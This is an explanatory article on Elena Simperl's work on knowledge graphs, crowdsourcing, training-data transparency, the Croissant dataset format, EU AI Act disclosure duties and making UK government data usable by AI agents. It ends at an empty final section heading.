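# Elena Simperl on data governance and human-centred AI

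## From knowledge graphs and crowdsourcing to data for AI

Elena Simperl is a professor of computer science at King's College London who studies the data that AI systems depend on, including where it comes from, who looks after it, and what say people have in its use. She started in knowledge engineering, a branch of AI in which people record facts and concepts in a form that computers can reason over. She then moved to crowdsourcing and open data, and more recently to the data behind large AI models. Most of this work is co-authored, and some of it appears under an institution's name.

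She has co-directed the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence since May 2025, according to *Meet*, a King's College London profile. Her staff page there, *Elena Simperl*, lists her as co-chair of the working group behind Croissant, an open format for describing machine-learning datasets. She is also director of research at the Open Data Institute (ODI) in London, where she leads a programme on data-centric AI.

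Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt founded the ODI in 2012, when both were professors at Southampton. When it opened, the University of Southampton described its first task as promoting innovation from the government's open data policy (*Southampton leads the world on emerging open data industry*, 2012). Open data is data that anyone may access, use and share. The ODI is a non-profit company, independent of government, funded by grants and by selling training and consultancy to organisations that want to handle data better. It therefore has a financial interest when its reports recommend that organisations pay attention to their data.

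### Basic terms

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and people then adapt to many uses. Training data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. Metadata is data about a dataset, such as its source, date and licence and the meaning of its columns. Without it, a user might not know whether a column headed "temp" refers to temperatures or temporary staff. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and processes that determine who may collect, use, share and change data, and who is responsible for it.

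Data-centric AI is work that improves AI through the data it uses, not only through the model. For example, if an image classifier confuses two species of bird, its makers can correct the labels on the training photographs instead of building a bigger network. The ODI programme uses the term more broadly. The OECD's author page *Elena Simperl* describes the programme's subject as the "socio-technical data infrastructure" of AI, which includes the people and institutions around a dataset as well as the files.

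Human-centred AI is the vaguest of these terms. The ODI's *Elena Simperl* uses the slogan of AI that works "for" people rather than "on" them. Its more useful idea is that many AI systems make decisions from data the public cannot see, understand or challenge. On that reading, a system becomes more human-centred as the people it affects become able to see, understand and challenge the data it uses.

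### How a knowledge graph stores a fact

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities linked by relations. The largest one that the public can edit is Wikidata, which supplies the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages. It has more than 100 million entities ("items") and about 10,000 kinds of relation ("properties"), according to *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), which Simperl co-wrote.

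Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, another paper with Simperl among its authors, use the painter Diego Velázquez as an example. Velázquez is item Q297, and "date of birth" is property P569. A statement joins the two to a value:

⟨Q297, P569, the date⟩

The statement is itself a node in the graph, and it links to another node that holds its reference, the Spanish Biographical Dictionary. The same reference node also supports the statement about the date of Velázquez's death. If the date of birth is wrong, an editor changes one value, and any program that queries the graph afterwards gets the new date.

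A language model has no such entry. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text. When someone asks for the painter's date of birth, the model computes how probable each continuation is and produces a likely one. The result is nearly always right for a famous painter, but the same procedure can produce a wrong date for an obscure one in an equally fluent sentence, an error known as a hallucination. The weights contain no reference to a dictionary that a reader could check, and no single value that an editor could correct.

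In the King's College London profile, Simperl concludes from this contrast that hallucinations "start to disappear" when a system can draw on knowledge that people have curated, which is what she means by grounding. She also concludes that looking up trusted facts is "orders of magnitude cheaper" than predicting them anew each time, and more environmentally sustainable.

The profile gives no figures for the second claim, and its truth depends on what the lookup replaces. A search engine can answer the Velázquez question from a fact box without running a large model, so the claim is plausible there. In many current chatbots and agents, however, the model reads the question, writes a search query, reads the results, perhaps searches again, and then writes an answer. Running the query takes very little computation, but an answer with retrieval can take more computation than one straight from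 the weights because the model also has to read and write at each step. Retrieval may save resources elsewhere, since a smaller model can suffice if it doesn't have to store the facts, and correcting a database takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. But the facts also have to be maintained, and in Wikidata's case volunteers do most of that work.

The stronger argument for retrieval is that readers can check the answer. Recent work at the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN), an open data charity, relies on this argument rather than on price. OKFN's *New Field Guide* (2026) covers connecting AI to government data in a way that builds trust, and *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) marks the end of a project that connected AI to open data portals.

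Even then, the word "trusted" in Simperl's phrase needs qualifying. Wikidata deliberately allows conflicting claims about the same thing, provided that each has a reference. As Amaral and colleagues explain, this shifts the question from whether a claim is true to whether its source is relevant and reliable. A fact from the graph is only about as reliable as its reference, which somebody has to find and enter.

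### Too little data, and why people supply it

Simperl worked in Innsbruck and Karlsruhe before moving to the University of Southampton in 2012. According to the King's College London profile, researchers at that time had sophisticated methods for building knowledge bases but not enough data to put in them. This shortage led her to look into how to encourage organisations to open their data and how to involve people in building shared knowledge bases.

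Her interest in contributors began a little before the move. The Technical University of Munich's page *Elena Simperl* lists INSEMTIVES, a European project (2009–2012) on combining human and computational intelligence to write machine-readable content. Her work with organisations came later, with the Open Data Incubator for Europe (2015–2017), which supported start-ups and small firms that wanted to build a business on open data, and Data Pitch (2017–2019), which brought start-ups together with organisations that held proprietary data. Both projects tried to increase the supply of data by supporting demand for it, on the reasonable view that an organisation has more reason to share data when somebody is waiting to use it.

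For individuals, Simperl and her colleagues ran experiments with paid microtasks, which are small online jobs, such as labelling a picture, that a requester gives to many people for a few pence each. In *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives* (2015), Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues, including Shadbolt, asked whether points, levels, badges and leaderboards would get more and better work out of people for the same money. In the first experiment, they paid workers two cents to describe one image with two keywords. One group of 600 people used an ordinary form, while another of 423 did the task in a game called Wordsmith and could carry on for as long as they liked.

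The players produced 41,206 keywords and the control group 1,200, but the control group could not have done more because the ordinary form allowed each worker exactly two keywords on one image, a limit the paper acknowledges. Agreement between annotators was also higher in the game, at 37.7% against 5.7%. The evidence for better quality was weaker in a second experiment, where workers labelled eleven images for ten cents. Agreement was still somewhat higher among players, but the ordinary form covered 48.4% of the keywords in a reference set, compared with between 41.2% and 47.1% for the three versions of the game.

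The second experiment also tested ways to keep people playing. When players tried to quit, the game offered them a reward to continue. When the reward was picked at random, 27% tagged at least one more image, compared with 77% when a statistical model chose the reward based on the behaviour of earlier players. Money accounted for the largest share of the successes with model-chosen rewards, which is consistent with what a later study found.

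*Qrowdsmith*, a 2023 paper by Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues, again including Simperl, returned to the question with a better control. The study recruited 800 people, 100 for each of eight set-ups, to count cars, bicycles, pedestrians and the like in street photographs whose correct counts were already known. This time everyone could continue without pay after the required rounds, whether or not their set-up had game elements. Nearly everyone did at least one extra round, even in the plain version. Workers in the two basic set-ups with game elements did about 10% more voluntary rounds in total than those in the plain counterparts, but the median worker did fewer, so a few very active workers probably account for the surplus. *Qrowdsmith* concludes that the game elements lowered both the quantity and the quality of work.

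They also compared rewards for staying on for eleven more rounds:

| Reward offered | Workers who received the offer | Workers who earned the reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payment of £0.50 | 96 | 34 | 35% |
| Points | 95 | 17 | 18% |
| Special badge | 93 | 16 | 17% |
| Power to see another worker's answers | 91 | 7 | 8% |

The two studies used different tasks and recruited on different platforms, so the second does not refute the first. But the first study's most striking number no longer counts as evidence for games, because people often continue when given the option. The lesson for anyone who needs labelled data is that paid workers respond best to pay.

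### Who keeps Wikidata going

Wikidata's editors are unpaid, and the difficulty there is that a few of them do most of the work. Simperl speaks of 25,000 human contributors working alongside hundreds of bots, programs that make simple repetitive edits. Koutsiana and colleagues cite statistics in which bots make 52% of all edits, and an earlier count in which 2% of registered editors made 95% of that group's edits. *Exploring and Eliciting Needs and Preferences from Editors for Wikidata Recommendations* (2022) reports that around 60% of editors contribute to ten items or fewer. Some of them are newcomers who never settle into the work and leave.

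Editors also have to agree on how to describe the world, for example on whether a new property is needed. Koutsiana and colleagues surveyed all Wikidata discussions and then read a sample of disputes closely. Open conflict was rare, but 62% of the controversial discussions closed without consensus. About half of them concerned how to carry out a task, so people had to know the project's policies well to argue at all. A quarter of the participants made a sensible point in one or two posts and did not come back. The community also took much longer to delete properties than to create them, which suggests poor early choices about structure may stay in the graph for some time.

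Amaral and colleagues studied the sources that this labour produces. In a random fifth of Wikidata from April 2020, they found that 77% of claims had at least one reference. They then sampled 385 references in each of six languages, 2,310 in all. Where a reference led to a database that a script could query, the script compared the record with the claim. Five paid crowd workers judged each of the other references, except for a small set that the researchers labelled themselves as a check on the workers.

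About 92% of the references supported the claim they were attached to. Only 67% came from sources that count as authoritative under Wikipedia's rules, and this share was 95% for Dutch and 91% for English, but 55% for Spanish and 52% for Japanese. Dutch references mostly lead to museums and heritage bodies and English ones to scientific databases, while Spanish and Japanese ones rely heavily on Wikipedia, which those rules do not accept as a source. The figures probably overstate the quality of Wikidata's references a little, because the sample included only links that still worked, which were 87% of those tried.

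Amaral and colleagues then used the crowd's judgements to train classifiers that could flag weak references across Wikidata without reading the sources. The best one judged relevance correctly 94% of the time, but a program that called every reference relevant would have scored about 92%. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the rare irrelevant references as much weight as the relevant ones, was 0.79 out of 1. Readers can make this comparison only because Amaral and colleagues published how they drew the sample, who labelled it, how far the labellers agreed and how many examples fell into each class.

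Developers of foundation models make the same kinds of choice about far more material, some of it produced by the same volunteers. Simperl says that Wikidata ends up in "pretty much every chatbot or search engine". Training data raises the same questions as a knowledge graph about where the material came from, who keeps it up to date and what its contributors agreed to. In the King's College London profile, she argues that an open approach to AI needs full transparency about training data, processing methods and decisions during development, and complains that most companies that call their models open publish only selected details. An editor who doubts Velázquez's date of birth can open the reference, but someone who doubts a chatbot's unsourced answer usually cannot find out which documents the model learned it from.

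## Opening up the data behind foundation models

Simperl argued for opening up training data in a 2023 article with Jack Hardinges and Nigel Shadbolt in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, *We Must Fix the Lack of Transparency...*. They objected that developers of generative AI do not publicly document what their datasets contain or how they use them. According to the ODI's summary, documentation is missing for the data used in initial training and in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks), and for how developers source and label that data.

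This makes it harder for developers who build on the models, and for researchers, ethicists and lawmakers, to deal with bias, harmful content, copyright or personal data. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool for bias against women but cannot look for the cause in the training data. The article proposes that model developers publish the missing documentation.

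In a 2024 policy paper, the ODI specifies what developers should publish about their data, including its size and source, who created it and how, what was filtered out, its licence, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. The ODI also cites AI researcher Margaret Mitchell's point that companies that publish anything tend to describe their fine-tuning data, although the much larger collections used for initial training are more likely to contain harmful or copyrighted material.

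### How much developers disclose

The ODI took its list from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. In the first edition, ten companies scored an average of 37 points on 100 indicators (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). In 2024 Worth, Snaith, Das, Thuermer and Simperl applied the same kind of scoring to AI systems that had already caused public concern.

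The researchers started with 642 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and filtered them down to 135, which involved 54 systems. They could identify the underlying model for only 25 of these systems. They then searched public documents about each model for ten kinds of information about its data, and gave one point for each kind they found.

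The average score was 2 out of 10. Nine of the 25 models scored zero, which is 36%, although the paper gives 40%. The ODI adds that fewer than 40% of the models met any given indicator, and that almost none came with details about copyrighted works, personal information or licences.

The researchers did not check their scores with the companies, so they may have missed documents that a company could have pointed out. Wan and colleagues did send companies their initial scores in 2025, and the exchange that followed raised those scores by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. But the average of 2 leaves out the 29 systems whose model the researchers could not identify. If each of those counted as zero, the average would be about 1.

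The ODI followed this study with its own AI Data Transparency Index, which assessed 22 models. It rated five of the providers as highly mature, six as medium and eleven as low. For a high rating, a developer had to provide detailed, accessible documentation, use transparency tools consistently, and explain the decisions behind the model. These criteria are closer to what a journalist or a patients' group needs than a count of disclosures, which can give a developer the same point for a figure buried in an appendix as for a clear explanation. They also leave more to the assessor's judgement. Two people who scored the Stanford index separately in 2025 agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 yes-or-no decisions, and assessors would probably agree less often on a rating such as "medium maturity".

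Both studies cover models that developers have since replaced. The 2025 Stanford index is more recent, but it covers the flagship models of May 2025. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found an average score of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also scored more strictly. Earlier editions gave points for disclosures that helped nobody, such as a statement that a language model could generate text.

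Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

The index has 34 indicators for what goes into a model, 20 of them about data and most of the others about computing. Companies met 9.2 of the 34 on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney met none. IBM, by contrast, scored 95 out of 100 across the whole index.

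### A common format for describing datasets

Most dataset documentation is ordinary prose, such as the dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Programs cannot reliably compare these cards. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024), to which Simperl was a core contributor, introduced a file with fixed headings that sits alongside a dataset and leaves the data unchanged. The format extends schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines.

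A Croissant record has four layers. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) illustrates them with PASS, a large collection of photographs that has no people in it:

| Layer | What it describes | Entries for PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | The dataset as a whole | Name, short description, Creative Commons licence, web address |
| Resources | The files | A spreadsheet and an archive of JPEG images, each with a download address and a checksum |
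| Structure | How the files fit together | One record per image, with its content, its hash and the date of the photograph |
| Semantics | What the values mean | The content is an image, the hash is text, the date is a date |

Suppose a program needs the date a particular photograph was taken. It opens the archive, picks the JPEG file and removes ".jpg" from the file name to get the hash, a code that identifies the image. It then finds the same hash in the spreadsheet and reads the date from that row. The record contains the instructions for these steps, so nobody has to work them out and write new code for each dataset. The program can also use the checksum, a code computed from the whole file, to confirm that it has downloaded the file the record describes.

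None of this explains how the photographs got into the collection or what the photographers agreed to. The required fields cover basic facts such as the name, licence, creator and date of publication. An optional extension for responsible AI can also describe collection and processing methods, sampling decisions, intended uses and known limitations, according to the ODI. Akhtar and colleagues also list labelling and participatory processes.

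Version 1.1 of the format, from January 2026, adds a standard way to record provenance. A record can now show that one dataset derives from another and how the data was changed. It can also cover individual labels, including the age and gender of the person who chose each one. This would help researchers who suspect that annotators' backgrounds skewed the labels, but it also means publishing personal data about the annotators.

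The new version can also express conditions of use as codes, such as one for non-commercial use only. On this basis, MLCommons (2026) calls Croissant an "active enforcer" of data governance, which goes too far. A code in a metadata file restrains nobody unless developers write software that obeys it, and the code must also be correct. The MLCommons specification describes an example dataset as open to general research for non-commercial purposes, but the code printed below that description permits health, medical or biomedical use. An AI agent checking whether it may use the dataset would go by the code.

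Croissant has spread quickly because the large repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML produce the records for the datasets they host. Akhtar and colleagues counted more than 400,000 such datasets in 2024. When version 1.1 came out, MLCommons reported a total of 700,000, while the ODI put the number on Hugging Face alone at over 800,000. These counts mostly reflect decisions by a few platforms and are little guide to the quality of the records. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) found that the platforms' automatic records sometimes mistook the type of a column or left out the structure of medical signal recordings altogether.

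There is also limited evidence that people find the Croissant format easy to work with. Akhtar and colleagues tested it with nine volunteers, all from the community developing it. But researchers now have a reason to learn it, because NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires a Croissant record with every submission to its dataset tracks.

For foundation models, the most important adopter of Croissant is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web many developers use for training. But a Croissant record describes a dataset, not the models trained on it, so a developer can train on a fully documented dataset without disclosing that they used it.

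### What the EU asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models", a legal category that covers most foundation models, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

While the code was in draft, the ODI submitted two rounds of comments. It asked for machine-readable documentation and suggested that datasets follow standards such as Croissant. The ODI co-chairs the Croissant working group, so it was partly recommending its own work, though anyone can use the format for free. It also wanted developers to give the full legal name of every organisation that labelled or pre-processed data for them, which would let researchers trace who did the work and under what conditions. It proposed letting small and medium-sized firms give approximate figures instead of exhaustive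 ones.

The final code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, meets only some of these requests. Its transparency chapter includes a form on which developers describe where their data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and how they checked it for bias and unsuitable material. Regulators can request the form, and companies that build on the model receive parts of it. The code only encourages developers to consider making the information public. The form covers the methods and resources behind the labelling, but not the names of the labelling firms.

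The final code is closer to the ODI's advice on web crawling. The ODI wanted developers to respect robots.txt, the file website owners use to state which pages automated programs may visit, and the code's copyright chapter commits signatories to doing so.

Developers must also publish a separate summary for the public, and the Commission released a template for it in the same month. In the summary, developers name the large public datasets they used, state whether they also used licensed, user or synthetic data, and list the web domains from which they took the most material. Large firms must list the top 10% of domains. Small firms have the kind of lighter duty the ODI had in mind, and list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Newspapers can probably use the list to check whether their sites were major sources, but it probably won't help the owners of small blogs.

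Other parts of the template are very coarse. Developers report how much text they used by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Neither the form nor the template requires a machine-readable format, and a summary does not give anyone access to the data. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* criticises the Act for giving developers, even open-source ones, no regulatory incentive to release their training datasets.

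These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise providers for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

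The main change so far is that developers risk a fine if they publish no summary. It is too early to tell whether this will produce better summaries. In 2025, before the Commission could impose fines, Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

### Secrecy, cost and proof

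Worth and colleagues say transparency is necessary for informed decisions and regulation but is not a "silver bullet". An accurate list of sources does not remove a harmful image from a dataset or pay the photographer who took it. Developers also dispute whether they should publish the list at all.

The ODI recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it cited competition and safety as its reasons for not describing how it had built the dataset. The competition argument has some merit, because selecting and filtering data does a lot to make one model better than another, and a rival could copy a detailed description of the process. But a rival would gain little from much of what the ODI asks for, such as whether a dataset contains personal information or what licence covers it. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* argues for minimum public standards that balance developers' needs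 against outside scrutiny. The EU attempts that balance by splitting disclosure between a confidential form and a public summary.

Developers also have a legal motive for not disclosing their training data. The ODI cites a *Washington Post* investigation which concluded that many companies do not document this data even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material. Wan and colleagues mention a copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Because such risks give companies good reason not to volunteer information, there is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory.

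IBM sells mainly to other companies, which are likely to ask about the data before they sign a contract, so its score is weak evidence that goodwill is enough. Stanford CRFM found that the four developers that sell mainly to companies earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models.

The work of documenting data is a weaker objection, at least for a single dataset. Al Attrach and colleagues cite an estimate that writing a Croissant record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. Their program produced valid records for nine test datasets, including a hospital database with hundreds of millions of rows, in under 33 seconds each. It runs on the owner's computer, which matters for hospitals and government departments that are not allowed to upload their data to a public platform. But the program works out only the structure of the files. It cannot determine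 from a table whether the patients consented, so somebody who knows has to add that. For billions of web pages there may be no such person, and most of the work is in finding information that nobody recorded at the time.

The objection that outsiders cannot check what developers publish is harder to answer. A checksum can show that two files are identical, but not that a developer trained a model on either of them. The Stanford index measures whether companies disclose information, and its scorers have no general way to check those disclosures against the training data. The Commission's new powers may help, because a regulator can demand evidence that a researcher cannot. Outsiders can also test whether a model appears to have learned particular material, as ODI researchers have done with UK government data, but such tests cannot reconstruct a whole training set.

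Accurate information can still be hard to use. Wan and colleagues had both an AI agent and a human team search for disclosures by six companies. The agent found plenty that the humans had missed about how companies distribute and monitor their models. But it added at most one item per company on training data and other inputs, and missed up to eight, probably because the details were deep in a few long documents. Records with fixed headings would make such details easier for people and agents to find, but would do less for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot learned from their posts on a health forum. The ODI acknowledges that current documentation mainly serves developers, and asks for ways to make it useful to communities and people without technical training.

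## Making public data usable by AI models and agents

People ask chatbots about benefits, taxes and other public services, and the UK government publishes much of the information needed to answer them well. In *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) tried to find out how much of this information language models had learned. Developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers ran two experiments on the models.

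### What models had learned by 2024

The first experiment estimated how much worse a model would answer questions about benefits if it had never seen the government's web pages on them. Retraining a model without those pages would have cost too much, so the researchers used "unlearning", which is roughly fine-tuning in reverse. Instead of lowering a model's loss (L), a measure of how badly it predicts a text, unlearning raises it on a target text and keeps it about the same on other text:

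L(θₜ₊₁, target) > L(θₜ, target)

L(θₜ₊₁, other) ≈ L(θₜ, other)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after step t. The target text was 20 government pages, 11 of them about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The other text came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law. Majithia and Simperl ran 1,000 steps on five small models: two versions each of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2B, and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. The number before "B" gives the model's size in billions of weights.

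Before and after unlearning, each model answered 18 questions on British benefits, such as whether students can claim Universal Credit, and a control question on welfare in the United States. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand against the government pages. Knowledge errors, which included wrong, missing and irrelevant facts, rose by 42.6% on average. The models wrote about as fluently as before, and their answers to the control question did not get worse.

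Unlearning made answers about how Universal Credit interacts with Child Benefit much worse, but had little effect on answers about mental health support for veterans. Majithia and Simperl attribute the difference to the availability of other sources. For each question, they counted how many of the first ten non-government Google results could answer it, and found that unlearning did less harm when there were more of them. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the 20 target pages dealt with the armed forces, so there was also less text on that subject to unlearn.

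The 42.6% also does not quite measure what a model would lack without government pages. Unlearning pushes a model away from a text, which may also weaken facts it learned from a newspaper or a charity. Unlearning a charity's pages on the same benefits would have been a useful comparison. The one control question was about another country, so it could not detect this problem.

The second experiment covered data.gov.uk, the UK government's open data portal, which mostly links to downloadable tables. The researchers picked five datasets, including the share of English households with a working smoke alarm and the number of injuries to rail workers. They gave base models, which continue a text, the start of a sentence or spreadsheet row with the figure missing. They used four wordings, each with zero, one or five earlier values as hints. They asked the chat versions a direct question. With three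 families of models, this made 195 tests.

The models gave the right figure in 5 of them. A sentence in the paper reverses the count, but the results table shows failures in almost every case. Majithia and Simperl conclude that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI", which is more than the test can establish. Gemma and Qwen also failed to recall the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population, which appear all over the web. A small model may not retain a number that was in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that the poor results on these controls weaken the finding, and that they tested few datasets and only small models.

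Those models are also old now. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so they don't need to have memorised the smoke alarm figure. Looking it up is also better for a statistic that changes every year. To do that, an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, must be able to find the right file, work out what it contains and load it.

### What makes a dataset ready for AI

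The ODI's answer is a checklist for organisations that publish data. Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *An actionable framework for AI-ready data*, drew it up from earlier frameworks, interviews with five experts and the ODI's own experience. Simperl and Shadbolt are co-authors. It has 13 requirements in three groups:

| Group | Requirement | What the publisher does |
|---|---|---|
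| Dataset | Standards | Uses recognised codes and formats, such as ISO dates |
| Dataset | Consistency | Uses one label for one thing, not "USA" in some rows and "United States" in others |
| Dataset | Visible imbalance | Shows which groups or categories have too few or too many records |
| Dataset | De-identification | Removes or disguises personal details and checks the right to share the rest |
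| Dataset | File format | Offers files that programs can load, such as CSV, and not only PDFs |
| Metadata | Machine-readable format | Uses a structured format such as Croissant |
| Metadata | Attachment | Delivers the metadata together with the data |
| Metadata | Technical details | Gives the size, structure, summary statistics and known gaps |
| Metadata | Supply chain | Records who collected the data, how, and what has changed since |
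| Metadata | Legal and social context | States the licence, limits on use and any consent conditions |
| Infrastructure | Portal | Lets people search for data and preview it |
| Infrastructure | API | Lets programs request exactly the data they need |
| Infrastructure | Version control | Labels each version and keeps a history of changes |

In December 2025 the ODI added a fourth group, governance. It asks publishers to write their access policies as code, document who is responsible for what, name a public contact and explain how to get access.

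Some of these requirements, such as attaching metadata to the dataset, matter more when a program works without a person watching. On Hugging Face, a program needs one query to load a dataset and another to get its metadata, so an agent can analyse a survey without seeing the note that it under-sampled rural areas.

Majithia and colleagues tried the framework on three datasets. ERA5, an hourly record of the world's weather since 1940, met every requirement that applied to it. They also judged the human insulin entry in the Protein Data Bank to be AI-ready, but not Re-LAION-2B, a huge collection of links to captioned images, even though it fully met eight requirements and the insulin entry only seven. The verdicts differed because Re-LAION-2B failed two requirements outright, on personal information and attached metadata, while the insulin entry failed none.

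That is a reasonable judgement, but the framework has no rule for making it. Majithia and colleagues call readiness a spectrum, and it also depends on the task. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* recommends different quality measures for different uses. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding what to fix in a dataset than for certifying it as ready.

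### The blueprint for a national library

Labour promised a National Data Library before the 2024 election without explaining what it would be. Meroño-Peñuela, Massey, Andrew Newman and Simperl offered a design in *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (2025), which they wrote for a competition run by the Wellcome Trust and the Economic and Social Research Council.

The technical part starts with metadata in standard vocabularies, so that one search can cover the catalogues of many organisations. Analysis tools then examine the data itself and add what they find to the metadata. A researcher might combine several datasets, notice that they barely cover one group of people, and file a report that later users can see. Benchmarks and dashboards show how ready the library's datasets are for AI. The library would also host a few models trained on its data, to test whether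 training on a dataset leads to harmful results.

In the blueprint, language models would also help prepare the data by finding duplicate records, matching columns that have different names for the same thing, converting file formats and generating synthetic records where real ones are scarce. This could save much tedious work, but a model's plausible guess could be mistaken for an official figure. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues want metadata to record how much of a dataset a model produced, which would require extending existing standards.

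They propose a minimum governance standard for every dataset and every researcher, set out in a charter that members of the public help to write. Sensitive data would have stricter conditions. At INSIGHT, a research hub for eye health, a board that includes patients and medical experts already advises on access requests. The library could express some conditions in code, such as allowing users to copy a file but not modify it.

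They also advised the government to start early with a basic version containing public data, secure research environments and the catalogues of museums and archives. A year later the ODI built a basic version itself, with public data only.

### What happened when agents used the data

The prototype, NDL-Lite, contains 38GB of data and more than 100,000 files from six public-sector sources, according to Simperl's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*. The team restructured the files to fit the ODI's framework and published the data and code. The ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* concludes that getting started is not difficult.

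In Simperl's best example, an agent combined official data on electric-vehicle charging points with transcripts of parliamentary debates. In under a minute, it produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. A person would take far longer to find and read that material. But Simperl doesn't say whether the report was accurate, which an investor would also want to know.

The team had trouble using crime statistics. A search returned datasets with promising titles, but many were releases by single local authorities, which an agent could not compare or combine into national figures. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018. The team could not get a newer version through the Office for National Statistics (ONS) API, so they could not properly integrate it into the prototype.

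The ONS's economic statistics worked much better. They had no attached metadata, but they were up to date, clean and consistent, with descriptive titles. This suggests that some items on the ODI's checklist matter more than others. An agent can do a lot with a tidy, clearly titled table, but much less with a well-documented table from 2018 when the question is about crime today.

When official data was hard to use, the agents searched the internet instead and took statistics from sources that Simperl calls less reliable. An agent asked a question will usually try another route when the first file is too narrow or too old, and a web page that states a figure in a sentence is easy to use. The ODI describes this as agents "choosing" to look elsewhere, though they do so without any dislike of government data.

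The result is not always worse, since a newspaper article that quotes last month's official figure is a better source on current crime than the Home Office's old file. But the article may leave out how the police counted the crimes, or a commercial site may have no sound source at all, and the reader sees only a number presented as certain. Simperl's article uses individual failures to show that the problem exists, but does not measure how often it occurs.

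The two rounds of research point to different remedies. For models to remember government information, the government needs to get its text into developers' training data. Agents need current files, clear descriptions and working APIs, and improving these also helps people. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has tested this approach with legal data from the National Archives, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. GDS's *Data maturity* (2026) describes a hackathon with 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers, and reports early evidence of significantly better AI outputs.

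### One library or several, and for whom

Ben Goldacre, the Oxford doctor and researcher whose team built OpenSAFELY, has argued for a modular library rather than a monolithic one. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse NHS records without seeing them. They submit code, which runs where the records are held, and receive only checked results. A library made of parts like this could give health records, crime statistics and museum catalogues the separate safeguards they need. A fault or a bad contract in one part need not delay the others, and nobody would have to gather the nation's records in one place.

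The ODI's position is closer to this than the word "library" suggests. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues say that many of the building blocks already exist and that the government should connect them rather than rebuild them. They also recommend federation, in which organisations keep their own data and share it through common standards. NDL-Lite did copy everything into one place, which is harmless for 38GB of open data but would be a poor model for medical records. But modular systems can also fail, as in the crime example, where the old and new data were in separate services and the connection between them didn't work. The modular design is better for sensitive data, provided that somebody is responsible for making the parts work together.

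NDL-Lite contains no sensitive records, so it offers little evidence about how to make sensitive data usable, which is the harder problem. Many of the gains that ministers promise depend on personal data, which better open datasets cannot provide. For example, one government pilot is exploring whether officials could find households that need help with energy bills by linking records of earnings, welfare benefits and energy use.

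The ODI's main technical response is federated learning. A central server sends a model to several organisations, and each trains it on its own records and returns only the changed weights. The server merges these and sends the model out again, until further rounds bring little improvement. The records never leave their owners, though the returned weights can still leak information about them. This suits hospitals that want to train a shared model to detect a disease, but it can't be used to identify which families need a council's help with their bills, because that requires matching records about the same people. The ODI also recommends synthetic data for experiments and, in *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver*, technologies such as Solid, which lets people store their own data and decide who may use it. NDL-Lite did not test any of these three approaches.

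Simperl also warns that British start-ups and universities will lose out to large American and Chinese companies unless the government makes its data usable and equally available. But those companies can use open data too, and they may well gain the most from any improvement because they have more computing power and more customers. Her argument is stronger as a claim about the gap between firms. A large company can pay engineers to clean thousands of messy tables and a start-up with five staff cannot, so the start-up benefits more if the government cleans them once for everybody. The ODI also wants investment in British firms that prepare, label and audit data. Charging large users would be another way to keep some of the value in the UK, but a flat fee would hurt small firms most.

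### Where the government's library stands

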